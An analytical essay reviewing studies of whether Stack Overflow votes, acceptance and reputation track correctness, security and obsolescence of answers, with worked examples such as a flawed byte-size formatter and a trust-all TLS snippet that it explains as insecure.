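Some errors remain in code that runs even after thousands of people have read it. In 2010 Andreas Lundblad answered a question about how to display file sizes in readable form, such as "123.5 MB" for 123,456,789 bytes. Eight years later, a study of copying between Stack Overflow and GitHub found that his Java answer, which by then had more than a thousand upvotes, was the most copied on the site. Lundblad (2019) explains what is wrong with it in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!*

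The original handles both decimal and binary units. For decimal units and sizes of at least 1,000 bytes, it comes down to this:

```java
int power = (int) (Math.log(bytes) / Math.log(1000));
char prefix = "kMGTPE".charAt(power - 1);
return String.format("%.1f %sB",
    bytes / Math.pow(1000, power), prefix);
```

The first line works out how many times the size can be divided by 1,000 before it drops below 1,000. The second picks the matching letter, k for one division and M for two. The third divides and rounds to one decimal place.

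With 999,999 bytes, the first line calculates log(999,999) ÷ log(1,000) ≈ 1.99999986 and drops the decimals, which leaves 1, so the letter is k. The third line divides 999,999 by 1,000 to get 999.999, which rounds to 1000.0. The output is "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB" because the code chooses the unit before it rounds, and rounding raises the number to 1000, where the unit should change to MB.

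Between 1,000 and 999,999 bytes, the error affects only the 50 sizes from 999,950 upwards, or about one in 20,000. If a thousand voters had each tried the code on ten random sizes from that range, there would be only about a 40% chance that any of them saw the wrong output. Voters were therefore unlikely to find the bug by using the code, though they could have found it by reasoning about the rounding.

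Lundblad's correction switches to the next unit at 999,950 bytes. This fixes sizes up to nearly an exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes). Near that size, the limited precision of Java's decimal numbers causes the same kind of error, so he had to adjust the code further. He writes that he would not copy the final version into production code.

When Lundblad wrote his account, the question had 22 answers, and all of them had this bug or a variation of it, so better voting could not have put a correct one at the top.

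ExampleCheck would do badly on this snippet too. One of its patterns requires a program to compare a position with the length of the text before calling `charAt`. Lundblad's code has no such check, so the tool would probably flag it. The alarm would be false, because even the largest number that fits in the variable, about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, makes the code pick the sixth and last letter. The tool would also miss the rounding error, because that error involves no missing call or check of the kind the patterns describe.

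How much the bug matters depends on the program. On a download page, "1000.0 kB" is slightly ugly but harmless. But a program that reads the text and accepts at most three digits before the decimal point could fail.

### The case for votes and acceptance

Askers and voters should be better at spotting errors that appear when the code runs than at spotting API misuse. Yang and colleagues' manual check of accepted answers gives this some support. In a sample restricted to runnable Python snippets of more than one line, they judged 45 of 50 correct. Of these, 33 answered the question in full and 12 were incomplete, such as a few repaired lines that the asker had to merge into the original program. The sample was small, the researchers relied on their own reading of the snippets, and there were no unaccepted answers for comparison. Still, the 90% rate suggests that acceptance is some indication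 of correctness.

The five-point gap may also understate the advantage of recognised answers. ExampleCheck flags an answer if it finds at least one violation, so longer code has more chances to be flagged, and accepted answers tend to be longer than competing answers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a recognised answer contains two error-prone calls, each with a 16% risk of misuse, and an unrecognised answer contains one, with a 34% risk. The tool would flag the recognised answer 29% of the time (1 − 0.84² ≈ 0.29) and the unrecognised answer 34% of the time, although the unrecognised answer's risk per call is more than twice as high. A fair comparison would count violations per call.

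Differences in readership could also hide a link between higher votes and fewer errors. Flagged answers averaged 8,365 views, compared with 7,276 for the others, so they had more chances to collect upvotes. The line Zhang fitted to the raw scores does not adjust for views.

Yang and colleagues found another positive sign. They used 100 of the site's most upvoted Python questions as Google searches and tested the accepted answers that came back. Of the snippets in the first results, 30.8% ran, compared with 25.6% of all Python snippets from accepted answers. They suggest that popular questions attract more complete code. I would not rely on this, because with only a hundred searches the difference could be due to chance, and the votes were on the questions. Those votes can be a poor guide to the answers, since a badly written question can still have a good answer. Mondal, Rahman and Roy (2023),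 in *Do Subjectivity and Objectivity Always Agree?*, report that about half of the questions that received working solutions had more downvotes than upvotes.

Crowd workers tended to agree with askers, which is the closest we have to independent human judgement. But the workers did not test the code, so a convincing answer with a hidden bug could have persuaded them as easily as the asker.

A stronger study would take several answers to the same question, add whatever context each snippet needs, run the same tests on all of them and compare pass rates by score and acceptance. None of the studies here did that. The results would depend heavily on the tests. For example, the byte-count snippet fails only for a few sizes just below a change of unit, so a test suite without those sizes would miss the error.

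## Are highly voted and accepted answers more secure?

Neither votes nor acceptance seems to indicate whether an answer is secure. Chen, Fischer and colleagues read 1,429 answers with Java security code for *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) and judged 644 of them (45%) insecure. Accepted answers were insecure at almost the same rate as the rest, and insecure answers ranked as high by score as secure ones. By contrast, when Zhang's team looked for API misuse, accepted and upvoted answers had a five-point advantage.

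### Finding and labelling the answers

Chen's team started with Stack Overflow's more than 40 million posts and kept answers to questions with any of 93 tags, such as "java" or "ssl". They then used a tool that identifies which library a piece of code calls, which left 25,855 snippets that probably used a security library. Of these, they kept only code that appeared on the site at least twice in similar form, a total of 8,690 snippets in 2,657 groups of near-copies.

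The study used groups of duplicated code because such code probably reaches more readers and because similar snippets are easier to judge consistently. After reading all 8,690 snippets, the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the groups as irrelevant to security. The remaining snippets came from 785 secure and 644 insecure answers. The researchers counted an answer as insecure if it contained at least one insecure snippet.

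The rules came from *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, an earlier study of Android apps by Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017). Felix Fischer worked on both studies. A snippet that broke any rule counted as insecure. One that used a security library and broke no rules counted as secure, so "secure" means only that the code had no fault on the list. The table gives example rules, the share of insecure answers and the mean scores. The *p*-values come from Mann-Whitney tests on the scores.

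| Category | Examples of insecure code | Share insecure | Mean score, secure | Mean score, insecure | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS connections | accepts any certificate; allows TLS versions below 1.1 | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | uses an outdated method such as DES; has the key written into the code | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | uses an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
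| Hashing (reducing data to a short fingerprint) | uses MD5 or SHA-1 for signatures or passwords | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | uses Java's ordinary generator; starts from a fixed value | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All | | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

Secure and insecure answers often differ in only one setting. AES, a common encryption method, works on text in blocks. In ECB mode it encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks look identical afterwards and an eavesdropper can see patterns. CFB mode avoids this by making each block depend on the one before. A user with 27,700 reputation points posted almost the same code twice, once with ECB and once with CFB, because each asker wanted a different mode, and didn't mention the weakness of ECB. Both versions encrypt and decrypt correctly, so an asker couldn't find out which is secure by trying them. Chen's team examined ten groups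 that mixed secure and insecure code, and in all of them the versions differed in settings like this.

### Code that makes the error go away

TLS answers were the least reliable, with 355 of 505 insecure. Many contained some version of this code:

```java
TrustManager[] trustAll = { new X509TrustManager() {
    public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String type) {}
    public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String type) {}
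    public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() {
        return new X509Certificate[0];
    }
}};
SSLContext context = SSLContext.getInstance("TLS");
context.init(null, trustAll, new SecureRandom());
HttpsURLConnection.setDefaultSSLSocketFactory(context.getSocketFactory());
HttpsURLConnection.setDefaultHostnameVerifier((host, session) -> true);
```

In a Java program, a trust manager checks whether a server's certificate can be trusted. Java passes the certificate to `checkServerTrusted`, which should throw an exception if something is wrong with it. Here the method is empty, so it accepts every certificate. The last line also turns off the check that the certificate belongs to the intended server. Because the last two lines change defaults, they affect every later connection the program makes through the same class.

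Askers usually find this code after Java throws an exception. In a typical case, a company's test server uses a self-signed certificate, which Java doesn't recognise. The code works on any server without changes.

The proper fix is to give the program the certificate it should trust and have the trust manager check against it. That takes more code, and the asker has to obtain the right certificate, so nobody can post a version that works for everyone. Chen and colleagues think many users voted for the insecure code because it was simple and did get rid of connection errors.

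The largest insecure group in their sample had 32 near-copies of this code. Askers accepted 13 of the 32 answers (41%), about the same as the 38% for the whole sample. Only one answer warned against using the code in production. Six had a comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had no warning.

Accepting any certificate may be a reasonable shortcut for the test server, and the asker may know to remove the code later. But a reader who is writing a banking app can't tell from the accepted mark that the answer was accepted for use on a test server.

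### A mean of 14 against 5

The abstract of the Chen paper reports that insecure answers scored 14 on average and secure ones 5. But with groups of this size, the *p*-value of 0.97 corresponds to a Cliff's delta of about 0.001, so an insecure answer was about as likely to score below a secure one as above it.

A few extremely popular insecure answers could explain the gap in the means. Across 644 answers, a 9-point difference in the mean adds up to about 5,800 points, which is the total from twenty answers with 290 extra points each.

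Readership also explains part of the difference. Pages with insecure answers averaged 36,580 views, and pages with secure answers averaged 18,713. Insecure answers scored 0.38 points per thousand views and secure answers 0.27, so adjusting for views reduces the ratio of their scores from almost three to about 1.4.

Insecure answers ranked significantly higher in only one category in the table, random numbers, with a large delta of 0.58. I would not give this result much weight, because the category holds only about 2% of the answers, and with five categories to test, there is an 18% chance that at least one reaches *p* = 0.04 by luck (1 − 0.96⁵).

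Chen and colleagues conclude that users are more attracted to insecure answers and can't rely on votes to find secure ones. The scores support the second claim well, but not the first. With 1,429 independent answers, a delta of more than about 0.06 in either direction would have been statistically significant, so any tendency the test missed is probably negligible.

### Acceptance and reputation

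In the sample, 239 of the 536 accepted answers (44.6%) were insecure, compared with 405 of the 893 answers that were not accepted (45.4%). The difference is less than one percentage point.

This result is less precise than the one for scores. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of accepted answers to about 5 points against them. The result is therefore compatible with a gap like the five-point one for API misuse, but not with a large advantage for accepted answers.

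Chen's team also found that people who wrote secure answers had more reputation points on average than those who wrote insecure ones (18,654 against 14,678), but the effect size (delta) was only 0.07. For TLS, the people who wrote insecure answers had the higher average. In the body of the paper, 71 of the 208 answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, are insecure (34%). The introduction gives 26 of 72 (36%) without explaining the difference.

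The 34% is a high rate, and the team presents it as a failure of the reputation system. But if the figures in the body are right, 47% of the other 1,221 answers were insecure, so trusted users did better by about 13 points, a far larger gap than for score or acceptance. With the introduction's figures, the gap shrinks to 9 points and could be due to chance. Either way, part of the gap may come from the topics trusted users choose to answer, since someone who avoids TLS questions will look safer in this sample.

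High reputation doesn't guarantee knowledge of security. One Android expert with 17,700 points, in the top 2% of users, had posted nine insecure snippets. Seven used an old version of TLS and two trusted every certificate. Chen and colleagues found no sign of bad intentions and assume the user didn't know the code was insecure. Points earned in one field can lead readers to trust a user's answers in another.

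### Snippets that ended up in Android apps

Two years earlier, Fischer and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about votes. They collected security-related snippets from Android posts up to March 2016, labelled the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers by hand, and trained a classifier to label those from questions. They then searched 1.3 million free Google Play apps for copies. About 15% of the apps contained at least one insecure snippet that also appears on Stack Overflow. The team acknowledges that a match does not prove the developer found the code there, because the app and the post could both have taken it from a third site.

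They found 31% of the 1,360 answer snippets insecure, compared with 45% of answers in the Chen sample. Much of that difference seems to come from how the snippets were counted. The 1,360 include 342 that had nothing to do with security, and the totals only add up if these were counted as secure. Excluding them raises the insecure rate to 41%.

Among answers whose code turned up in apps, those with secure snippets averaged 4.8 points and those with insecure snippets averaged 4.4. Fischer and colleagues took this as a sign that voters favor secure code, but a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence for that, especially without a significance test.

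The figures are also inconsistent. Insecure answers with a security warning averaged 15.5 points and those without one averaged 6.2, so the average for all insecure answers should fall between those values, but it is reported as 4.4. The averages must come from different sets of snippets.

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of snippets. The 2017 comparison includes only code that had ended up in apps, which they argue makes it unrepresentative of what Stack Overflow's readers see. The point is fair, but their own sample consists of code that people had posted more than once, which is also unusual. I'm not sure the disagreement needs much explaining, since neither study found a clear tendency for secure or insecure answers to score higher.

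In the 2017 data, secure answers received about twice as many points per view as insecure ones, because insecure answers averaged 8,117 views and secure answers 4,341. This is the only possible sign in that data that voters hold back from insecure code. In the Chen data, insecure answers received more points per view. A few popular answers can change these averages substantially, so they can't settle whether voters favour secure code.

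The figure of 15.5 for answers with warnings is probably not an effect of the warnings but of popular answers collecting both votes and warnings. The answers with warnings had more views (16,534 against 10,001). A user who spots the weakness can comment and downvote, but one downvote makes no visible difference if fifty others have upvoted the answer because it fixed their error.

Warnings did not seem to stop people copying either. The most copied insecure snippet, an empty trust manager found in 180,388 apps, had warnings in its comments. Among insecure answers, the quarter copied into apps most often had slightly higher scores than the quarter copied least, 7.2 against 6.4. It is unclear whether developers were following the score or just finding the same pages as everyone else.

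### Other frameworks and languages

Developers also silence error messages from Spring Security, a Java framework that handles logins and permissions for web applications. It protects against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to another site, for example to change a password. Spring rejects such requests unless they include a secret token, so legitimate requests also fail if the developer's own forms lack the token.

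Meng, Nagy and colleagues read 497 posts about Java security (503 in later accounts) for *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2017) and found vulnerabilities in the code of some accepted answers. According to *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019), every accepted answer they found to a CSRF failure recommended turning off CSRF protection. One grateful user replied that "Adding csrf().disable() solved the issue!!!"

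Turning it off is harmless for some services, such as those that no browser logs into. But the fact that every accepted answer recommended it suggests that askers were judging answers by whether the request went through, as they did with the TLS answers. This does not show that accepted answers are less secure than unaccepted ones, which may have recommended the same thing.

There is similar evidence for Python. In *Snakes in Paradise?*, Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019) searched the code in answers to questions that programmers had cited in Python files on GitHub, looking for the names of functions known for insecure use. According to *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025), 9.8% of 7,444 accepted answers contained at least one. Rahman's team also found no significant difference in reputation between people who posted insecure code and people who didn't (delta = 0.01).

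Searching for function names can find a function that runs text as code, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could supply the text. The 9.8% also doesn't show whether accepted answers are more secure, because there is no rate for unaccepted answers to compare it with.

In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) examined C++ answers that programmers had linked to from GitHub. After removing exact duplicates, they had 2,056 snippets from 1,325 answers, including older versions of edited answers. Reviewers found 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers, or about 5% of the answers. The mean score across the whole set was above 82, so high scores don't rule out vulnerabilities. The study focused on how the code spread, rather than on whether the 69 vulnerable answers scored higher or lower than the others.

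The 5% is not comparable with the 45% for Java, because Verdi's team reviewed all kinds of C++ code, while Chen's looked only at code that uses security libraries, where there is far more to get wrong. The C++ code was also hard to judge. Before discussion, the three main reviewers reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.26, and the group settled the disputed cases by majority vote.

One of the 69 answers is popular but wrong in several ways. It is the accepted answer to a question about how to generate a random string of letters and digits, and it had a score of 263 when Verdi's team wrote about it. The code picks characters from a list of 62, but C++ stores an invisible end-of-text character after the last one, and the version that the team printed can pick that character too. This happens on average once in 63 picks and cuts the string short.

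For a string of ten characters, this happens about 15% of the time (1 − (62/63)¹⁰), so a careful tester could well notice it. The code also uses C++'s old random function with the same starting value each time, so it produces the same sequence whenever the program runs. This is fine for sample data but dangerous for passwords. Commenters had pointed out problems under the answer.

Verdi and colleagues reported vulnerabilities to 174 GitHub projects and received 15 replies. Nobody disputed the findings, but eight developers said they kept the code because it would never be exposed online. The researchers call this a dangerous assumption because software gets reused. The developers' reasoning still has some merit, since whether code is secure depends partly on where it runs. If an asker knows that a program will only run on one laptop, they could be right to accept an answer that a reviewer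 correctly marks as insecure.

### Acceptance in edited answers

The only other direct comparison of accepted answers with the rest comes from Hong and colleagues, who built DICOS, a tool for C, C++ and Android code. It compares the first and latest versions of an answer and looks for changes to security-sensitive functions, to the program's control flow, and to security-related words in the surrounding text. If it finds at least two of these three kinds of change, it classes the answer as insecure. Jallow and Bugiel report that, in the original study, DICOS classed 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others as insecure.

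This is limited support for the Chen result, because the method can flag only answers that somebody has edited. It misses insecure answers that nobody has edited, which may include most of the 32 copies of the trust-all code. Accepted answers may also attract more edits than others, which would raise their flagging rate for reasons unrelated to what askers chose.

On newer data, Jallow and Bugiel got rates of 7.72% for accepted answers and 6.61% for others, so accepted answers went from slightly better to slightly worse. I would not rely on either number, because only 11% of the tool's alarms were right in a sample they checked by hand. The two rates are also inconsistent with the paper's overall rate of 2.9%, which would have to lie between them.

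### Judging old answers by newer rules

One objection to Chen and colleagues is that they applied recent security rules to answers dating back to 2008. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, four used TLS 1.0. Java's standard library did not support a newer version of TLS until 2011, so the people who posted those four answers could hardly have done better, and voters in 2009 could not have penalised a weakness that nobody had yet demonstrated.

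Six of the 17 trusted every certificate, though, which was as unsafe in 2008 as it is now. Another six used MD5. Chen's team dates MD5's failure to around 2012, when the Flame malware exploited it, but cryptographers had already shown in 2004 how to produce two inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint. Answers recommending MD5 peaked in 2014, after both dates. In every year of the sample, at least 41% of the answers were insecure.

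Someone judging whether people voted sensibly in 2009 should apply the standards of that year. But a company training a coding assistant today needs code that is safe today, so an old answer that uses an outdated method is a bad example, even if its author could not have known better. Answers of all sorts go out of date in this way.

The rules can also become too strict as Java changes. They treat `SSLContext.getInstance("TLS")` as insecure because it doesn't specify a version and used to select TLS 1.0. The same line selects a newer version on current Java, so some answers have become more secure without being edited. But the rules also allow TLS 1.1, which is now officially deprecated.

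### Copies and comparisons across questions

Sampling only duplicated code may also have left out the insecure answers that voters rejected most clearly, because people are unlikely to repost a heavily downvoted answer. If so, votes are better at weeding out bad code than the study suggests, at least among the lowest-scored answers. Chen's team found that the sampled posts had more views than the ones they left out, which is consistent with a sample that leans towards successful answers.

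The copies are also not independent. Thirty-two versions of one mistake count as 32 insecure answers, but they may provide little more evidence than three or four would. The confidence intervals above were calculated as if the answers were independent, so the correct intervals are wider. The same caution applies to the gap for trusted users, since one prolific user can contribute several copies.

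The study also pools answers to different questions instead of comparing answers on the same page. If insecure answers were more common on busy pages, the pooled scores could show no preference for secure answers even if votes favoured the secure answer on every page that offered a choice. Chen's team found few signs of correction on individual pages, though one page with a 2011 answer recommending DES gained a secure alternative in 2013.

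### Would newer data change the result?

Jallow and Bugiel reviewed 42 security studies of Stack Overflow code and repeated six of them on newer data. Four gave significantly different results. In the Python study, the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. Edits may have made the code more secure, but something else about the data must also have changed, because the number of snippets that met the criteria fell from 529,054 to 239,575 even though there were more questions and answers than before.

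Some of the differences come from changes in method rather than from Stack Overflow itself. One of the six studies, by a different Zhang from the one who checked API misuse, had counted 11,748 C and C++ snippets with security weaknesses. Jallow and Bugiel counted 30,254, although the number of snippets long enough to include had grown by only about 30%. They used a newer version of the program that detects weaknesses, and they had to replace the step that identifies which snippets are C or C++.

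The six studies did not include the Chen study, but they included work on the same subject. Jallow and Bugiel followed 2,370 of the snippets that Fischer and colleagues had collected in 2016, and by 2023 only nine had changed from insecure to secure. They suspect that few people have the expertise to find and fix this kind of mistake. If the Java answers in the Chen sample have changed as little, applying the same rules today would give nearly the same labels.

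Users had posted 24,767 more answers on Java or Android cryptography since the 2016 data, an increase of 88%. Jallow and Bugiel could not label these because the classifier from the original study is not available. They expect the number of insecure snippets has grown but can't say whether the share has. They also did not compare the scores of old and new answers.

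## What happens to an answer's standing when it becomes outdated or is shown to be wrong?

An answer's standing usually changes very little when it becomes outdated or is shown to be wrong. It keeps the votes it already has, and the asker rarely comes back to move the accepted mark. Readers post corrections mostly as comments, which don't change the score or the accepted mark.

### Old votes stay in the score

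An upvote from 2012 still adds one point to an answer's score in 2026. The voter can withdraw it only if somebody has edited the answer since, and people whose problem went away years ago have little reason to return to the page. New readers can downvote the answer, but until autumn 2025 they needed 125 reputation points to do so. An old answer mostly drops in the ranking when a newer one collects more upvotes.

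A newer answer can take decades to overtake an outdated one in score. In an invented example, answer A gains 30 points a year from 2012 through 2017 and reaches 180. A new version of the software then makes it obsolete, and at the start of 2018 somebody posts answer B, which works with the new version. The question now has fewer visitors, so the two answers together gain only 20 points a year. B gets 14 of them, and A gets 6 from readers who have the old version or who never scroll past the first answer. The gap shrinks by 8 points a year, so A remains the top-scored answer until 2040. Even if every new point went to B, catching up would take nine years.

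### Answers that readers called obsolete

*An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the main study of the problem. (Its lead author, Haoxiang Zhang, is not the Zhang who looked for API misuse.) The team searched the site's data from August 2017 for answers with a comment that contained "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They dropped an answer if the same word appeared in the question or in any of its answers, because the whole discussion was then probably about old software. This left 52,177 answers.

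The team checked a random 669 of these against documentation and other sources, and 502 (75%) were obsolete. In one false alarm, a commenter wrote that a function's result was "obsolete" as soon as the program received it, and in another, a commenter wondered whether a future version of PHP might drop a feature. The team then kept drawing answers until they had 669 obsolete ones, which they used for the parts of the study that had to be done by reading.

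Of the 52,177 answers that readers called obsolete, 44.1% were accepted. The site had about 15 million questions and 23 million answers at the time, so if roughly half the questions had an accepted answer, about a third of all answers were accepted. That makes accepted answers over-represented in this group. They probably get more readers, and therefore more people who might complain, so this doesn't show that askers favour obsolete answers.

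Most of the complaints led to no edit or new answer. In the table, the figures for all 52,177 answers are upper limits because they include every later edit or new answer, whatever its purpose. The figures for the 669 confirmed cases include only changes that dealt with the obsolescence.

| After the comment | All answers (upper limit) | Confirmed obsolete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited the answer | 27.4% | 20.5% |
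| Somebody posted a new answer | 33.3% | 6.3% |

In at least 73% of the confirmed cases, nobody updated the answer or added a better one. Where somebody did, it took 118 days on average. One answerer told a commenter to feel free to make the change, adding "I honestly would, but I don't have the time". In the large set, accepted answers were later edited slightly more often than others (30.7% against 24.8%).

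Zhang and colleagues found no case, among about 23,000 accepted answers, in which the asker had moved the accepted mark to another answer. A count of zero is suspiciously low, because askers can switch at any time and a few probably would. The researchers say only that they used the "historical records of answers" for this check. If those records show only the current choice, the check would have missed every switch. The result fits the idea that askers rarely return, but it is weak evidence for it.

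### Legacy, invalid and merely superseded

Of the confirmed obsolete answers, 63.8% were legacy and 36.2% were invalid. A comment on one legacy answer about Rails, a framework for building web applications, noted that it was "obsolete in Rails ≥ 3.0.0". Someone who maintains an older Rails program could still use the answer and would be right to upvote it. The score doesn't record which version the voter had in mind, so that upvote also looks like a recommendation to someone using the new version. Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting such answers would hurt the people who still need them.

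Answers most often went out of date because outside libraries (31.7%) or the programming language itself (30.9%) changed. References that no longer worked or applied, such as dead links, accounted for another 15.5%. In September 2018, the team tested all 5.5 million links in Stack Overflow answers and could not open 11.9% of them. An answer that is little more than a link keeps its score when the linked page disappears.

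The team's other check, which also did not depend on anyone having complained, used RFCs (Requests for Comments), the numbered documents in which Internet standards appear. An official list records which RFCs have replaced others. Of the 21,591 answers the researchers found that mention RFCs, 10,793, just under half, mentioned one that a newer document had replaced. Only 611 of those answers (5.7%) had been updated to the newer version.

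Those 10,793 answers are not all wrong, though. The study classes every protocol-related answer in its manual sample as invalid because it assumes that nobody uses an obsolete protocol. One of its examples is RFC 2616, which described HTTP/1.1, a version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Later RFCs replaced the document, but HTTP/1.1 is still in wide use. An answer that cites RFC 2616 for the meaning of an error code is probably still correct, even though the citation is outdated. The RFC figures are good evidence that people rarely maintain answers, but much weaker evidence of how many answers no longer work.

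### Were most obsolete answers obsolete from the start?

For 58.4% of the 52,177 answers, the comment arrived within 24 hours of the answer. Software rarely changes overnight, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these answers were probably obsolete when their authors posted them. In one case, an answer about C# recommended a class called `SoapFormatter`, and three minutes later a commenter replied that it was obsolete and that `BinaryFormatter` should take its place. (Microsoft has since deprecated `BinaryFormatter` as well, because it is unsafe with data from untrusted sources.)

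The interpretation of an answer's votes depends on when it became obsolete. If it was already obsolete when it was posted, the asker and the first voters approved something that a better-informed reader would have rejected. If it became obsolete later, they may have been right at the time.

The 58.4% is reasonably accurate for the sample as a whole, but about a quarter of those answers are false alarms. Among truly obsolete answers, the share would be about 45% if all the false alarms came on the first day and about 78% if none did.

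The paper's abstract goes further and says that more than half of "the obsolete answers" were probably obsolete from the start. The data can't support that, because the sample leaves out answers whose ageing nobody mentioned. People also mostly comment early. For *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues labelled 3,000 random comments on answers by type, and more than half of the comments of every type had arrived within a day. One would therefore expect a similar share of early comments about obsolescence from commenting habits alone.

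A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 answers are obsolete when posted and 1,000 others become obsolete over the following years. Many people read the first group on the day they are posted, so 30 of the 100 get a comment saying they are obsolete. Years later, most readers who find that an answer no longer works try the next one, and only 20 of the 1,000 get such a comment. Among the 50 answers with comments, 30 (60%) were obsolete when posted, compared with 100 of all 1,100 obsolete answers (9%).

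Many cases appear to have gone unnoticed. The 52,177 answers are only 0.23% of all answers on the site, and even node.js, the tag with the highest rate, reached just 0.36%. In the random sample of 3,000 comments, 31 pointed out that an answer was obsolete. At that rate, the site's 32.3 million comments on answers would include about 330,000 such comments. The keyword search found 58,201, about a quarter of them presumably false alarms, so it may have caught only one in eight. The estimate is based on only 31 comments and could easily be off by a third, but the search clearly missed most comments about obsolete answers. For example, "this no longer works" contains none of the four keywords.

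Even the 330,000 include only cases in which somebody pointed out the problem. Zhang and colleagues also cite Ragkhitwetsagul and others, who examined Java code copied to Stack Overflow and found 66% of it outdated. In a survey by the same researchers, half of the top answerers knew about obsolete code on the site, but respondents rarely or never fixed it.

After node.js, the tags with the highest rates of noted obsolescence were ajax, android and objective-c, all tied to web or mobile software that changed quickly. This pattern is consistent with many answers being correct when posted and becoming outdated later, but also with many being outdated already when posted, since an answerer's knowledge is more likely to be out of date in a field that changes every few months.

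### Corrections in the comments

In July 2010, an asker accepted an answer that recommended `overflow:hidden`, a setting that hides whatever does not fit into its box on a web page. In March 2013, a user commented that the answer wasn't completely correct. By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote about the page, the comment had 1,135 points and the answer had 376.

The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because users can upvote a comment but not downvote it. The comment's 1,135 counts only upvotes, while the answer's 376 is upvotes minus downvotes. Readers may also have upvoted both because the answer solved most of their problem and the comment solved the rest. Still, more than a thousand people agreed that the answer had a flaw, and anyone who looks only at its score and accepted mark sees a well-regarded answer.

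Criticism like this is common. In the sample of 3,000 comments, 17.3% pointed out a weakness, including 7.9% about flaws or limitations, 4.6% about errors in the code and 1% about obsolescence. Another 5.1% supplied a correction. Of the comments on accepted answers, 77.1% came after the acceptance, so the asker usually chose before most of the discussion.

Late comments were also more often informative, which the researchers defined as doing more than praising the answer or discussing something irrelevant. 70.8% of first-day comments were informative, compared with 81.0% of those posted after more than a year. In one late comment, a user noted that code from January 2016 had stopped working by April 2017 and identified the part to change.

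Few of these comments led to a change in the answer. Of the 11.4 million answers with comments, 61.9% had never been edited, and at most 14.1% were edited after any comment. This limits tools such as DICOS, which can flag only edited answers and so misses mistakes discussed only in comments. The low rate of edits fits Jallow and Bugiel's finding that hardly any insecure snippets became secure over seven years.

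Stack Overflow's own rules are part of the reason people leave corrections in comments. Users with at least 2,000 reputation points can edit other people's answers directly, but everyone else's edits must be approved by reviewers. Zhang and colleagues show a suggested correction that two reviewers rejected because it "should have been written as a comment or an answer". Yet the site's guidelines tell users to correct an answer by editing it, not by commenting. A user who follows both instructions can't correct the answer, so many people reasonably ignore the guidelines and comment. For most types of comment, including corrections, the median reputation of the commenters was below 2,000.

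An edit that goes through changes an answer's text but not its score. If someone rewrites an outdated answer with 180 points, the new text keeps the 180 points, although nearly all the voters saw an earlier version. This is good for readers when the edit is right. For researchers, the score of an edited answer mixes votes on different texts. An edit also doesn't help people who already copied the earlier version.

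Comments about obsolescence tend to be helpful. In the study of obsolete answers, 78.6% of these comments gave some evidence, such as a version number or a link, and in 44.8% of cases a comment contained a solution. Since only 20.5% of the confirmed obsolete answers had an update, many of the fixes must have stayed in the comments. Of the comments about obsolescence, 73.5% were ranked first under their answer, but many of them may have been the only comment there, since answers with comments have fewer than three on average.

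### Comments that readers don't see

Late corrections are easy to miss on answers with many comments. Stack Overflow shows at most five comments under an answer and hides the rest behind a link. It ranks comments by score and puts older ones first when scores are tied. In *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that age nearly always decides the order, because about 87% of comments have a score of 0.

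As of September 2017, Stack Overflow was hiding 4.4 million comments under 1.3 million answers. It hid 92.9% of these comments because they were newer than a visible comment with the same score under the same answer. Under more than half of the 1.3 million answers, every comment had a score of 0, so readers saw the five oldest. A warning that an answer has stopped working necessarily comes late. One upvote would move it to the top of a list where every other comment has a score of 0, but people rarely upvote hidden comments.

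The hidden comments were about as useful as the visible ones. The researchers labelled 384 of each and judged 72.9% of the hidden comments and 75.3% of the visible ones informative, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They counted follow-up questions and extra examples as informative, which is generous, but the share of comments about weaknesses was also similar in both groups. In one case, a hidden comment noted that a function in an Android answer was deprecated, and none of the visible comments mentioned it. Google doesn't index hidden comments, so a Google search for the problem would not have found the warning.

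Comment hiding mostly affects prominent answers. Answers with hidden comments had an average score of 11.1, compared with 3.0 for other answers with comments, and their questions had more than twice as many views. These answers make up 5.8% of all answers but about 30% of the views. High-scored answers are therefore the most likely to have received a correction, but readers are also least likely to see a late correction on them.

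The researchers suggest replacing the shortest visible comments with the longest hidden ones. They compared such pairs in 384 answers where the short comment had fewer than 50 characters. They found that 51.3% of the short visible comments were praise or irrelevant, compared with 15.9% of the long hidden ones.

None of these studies measured what happens to an answer's votes after someone shows that it is obsolete. A critical comment could well slow upvotes or attract downvotes, and the site's data include the dates needed to check. Until someone checks, the claim that scores barely react is based on how scores work and on cases like the one with 1,135 points.

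### What Stack Overflow changed

Stack Overflow's staff told Zhang and colleagues that "obsolete info is an ongoing issue on the site" and were interested in tags that show which software version an answer is for.

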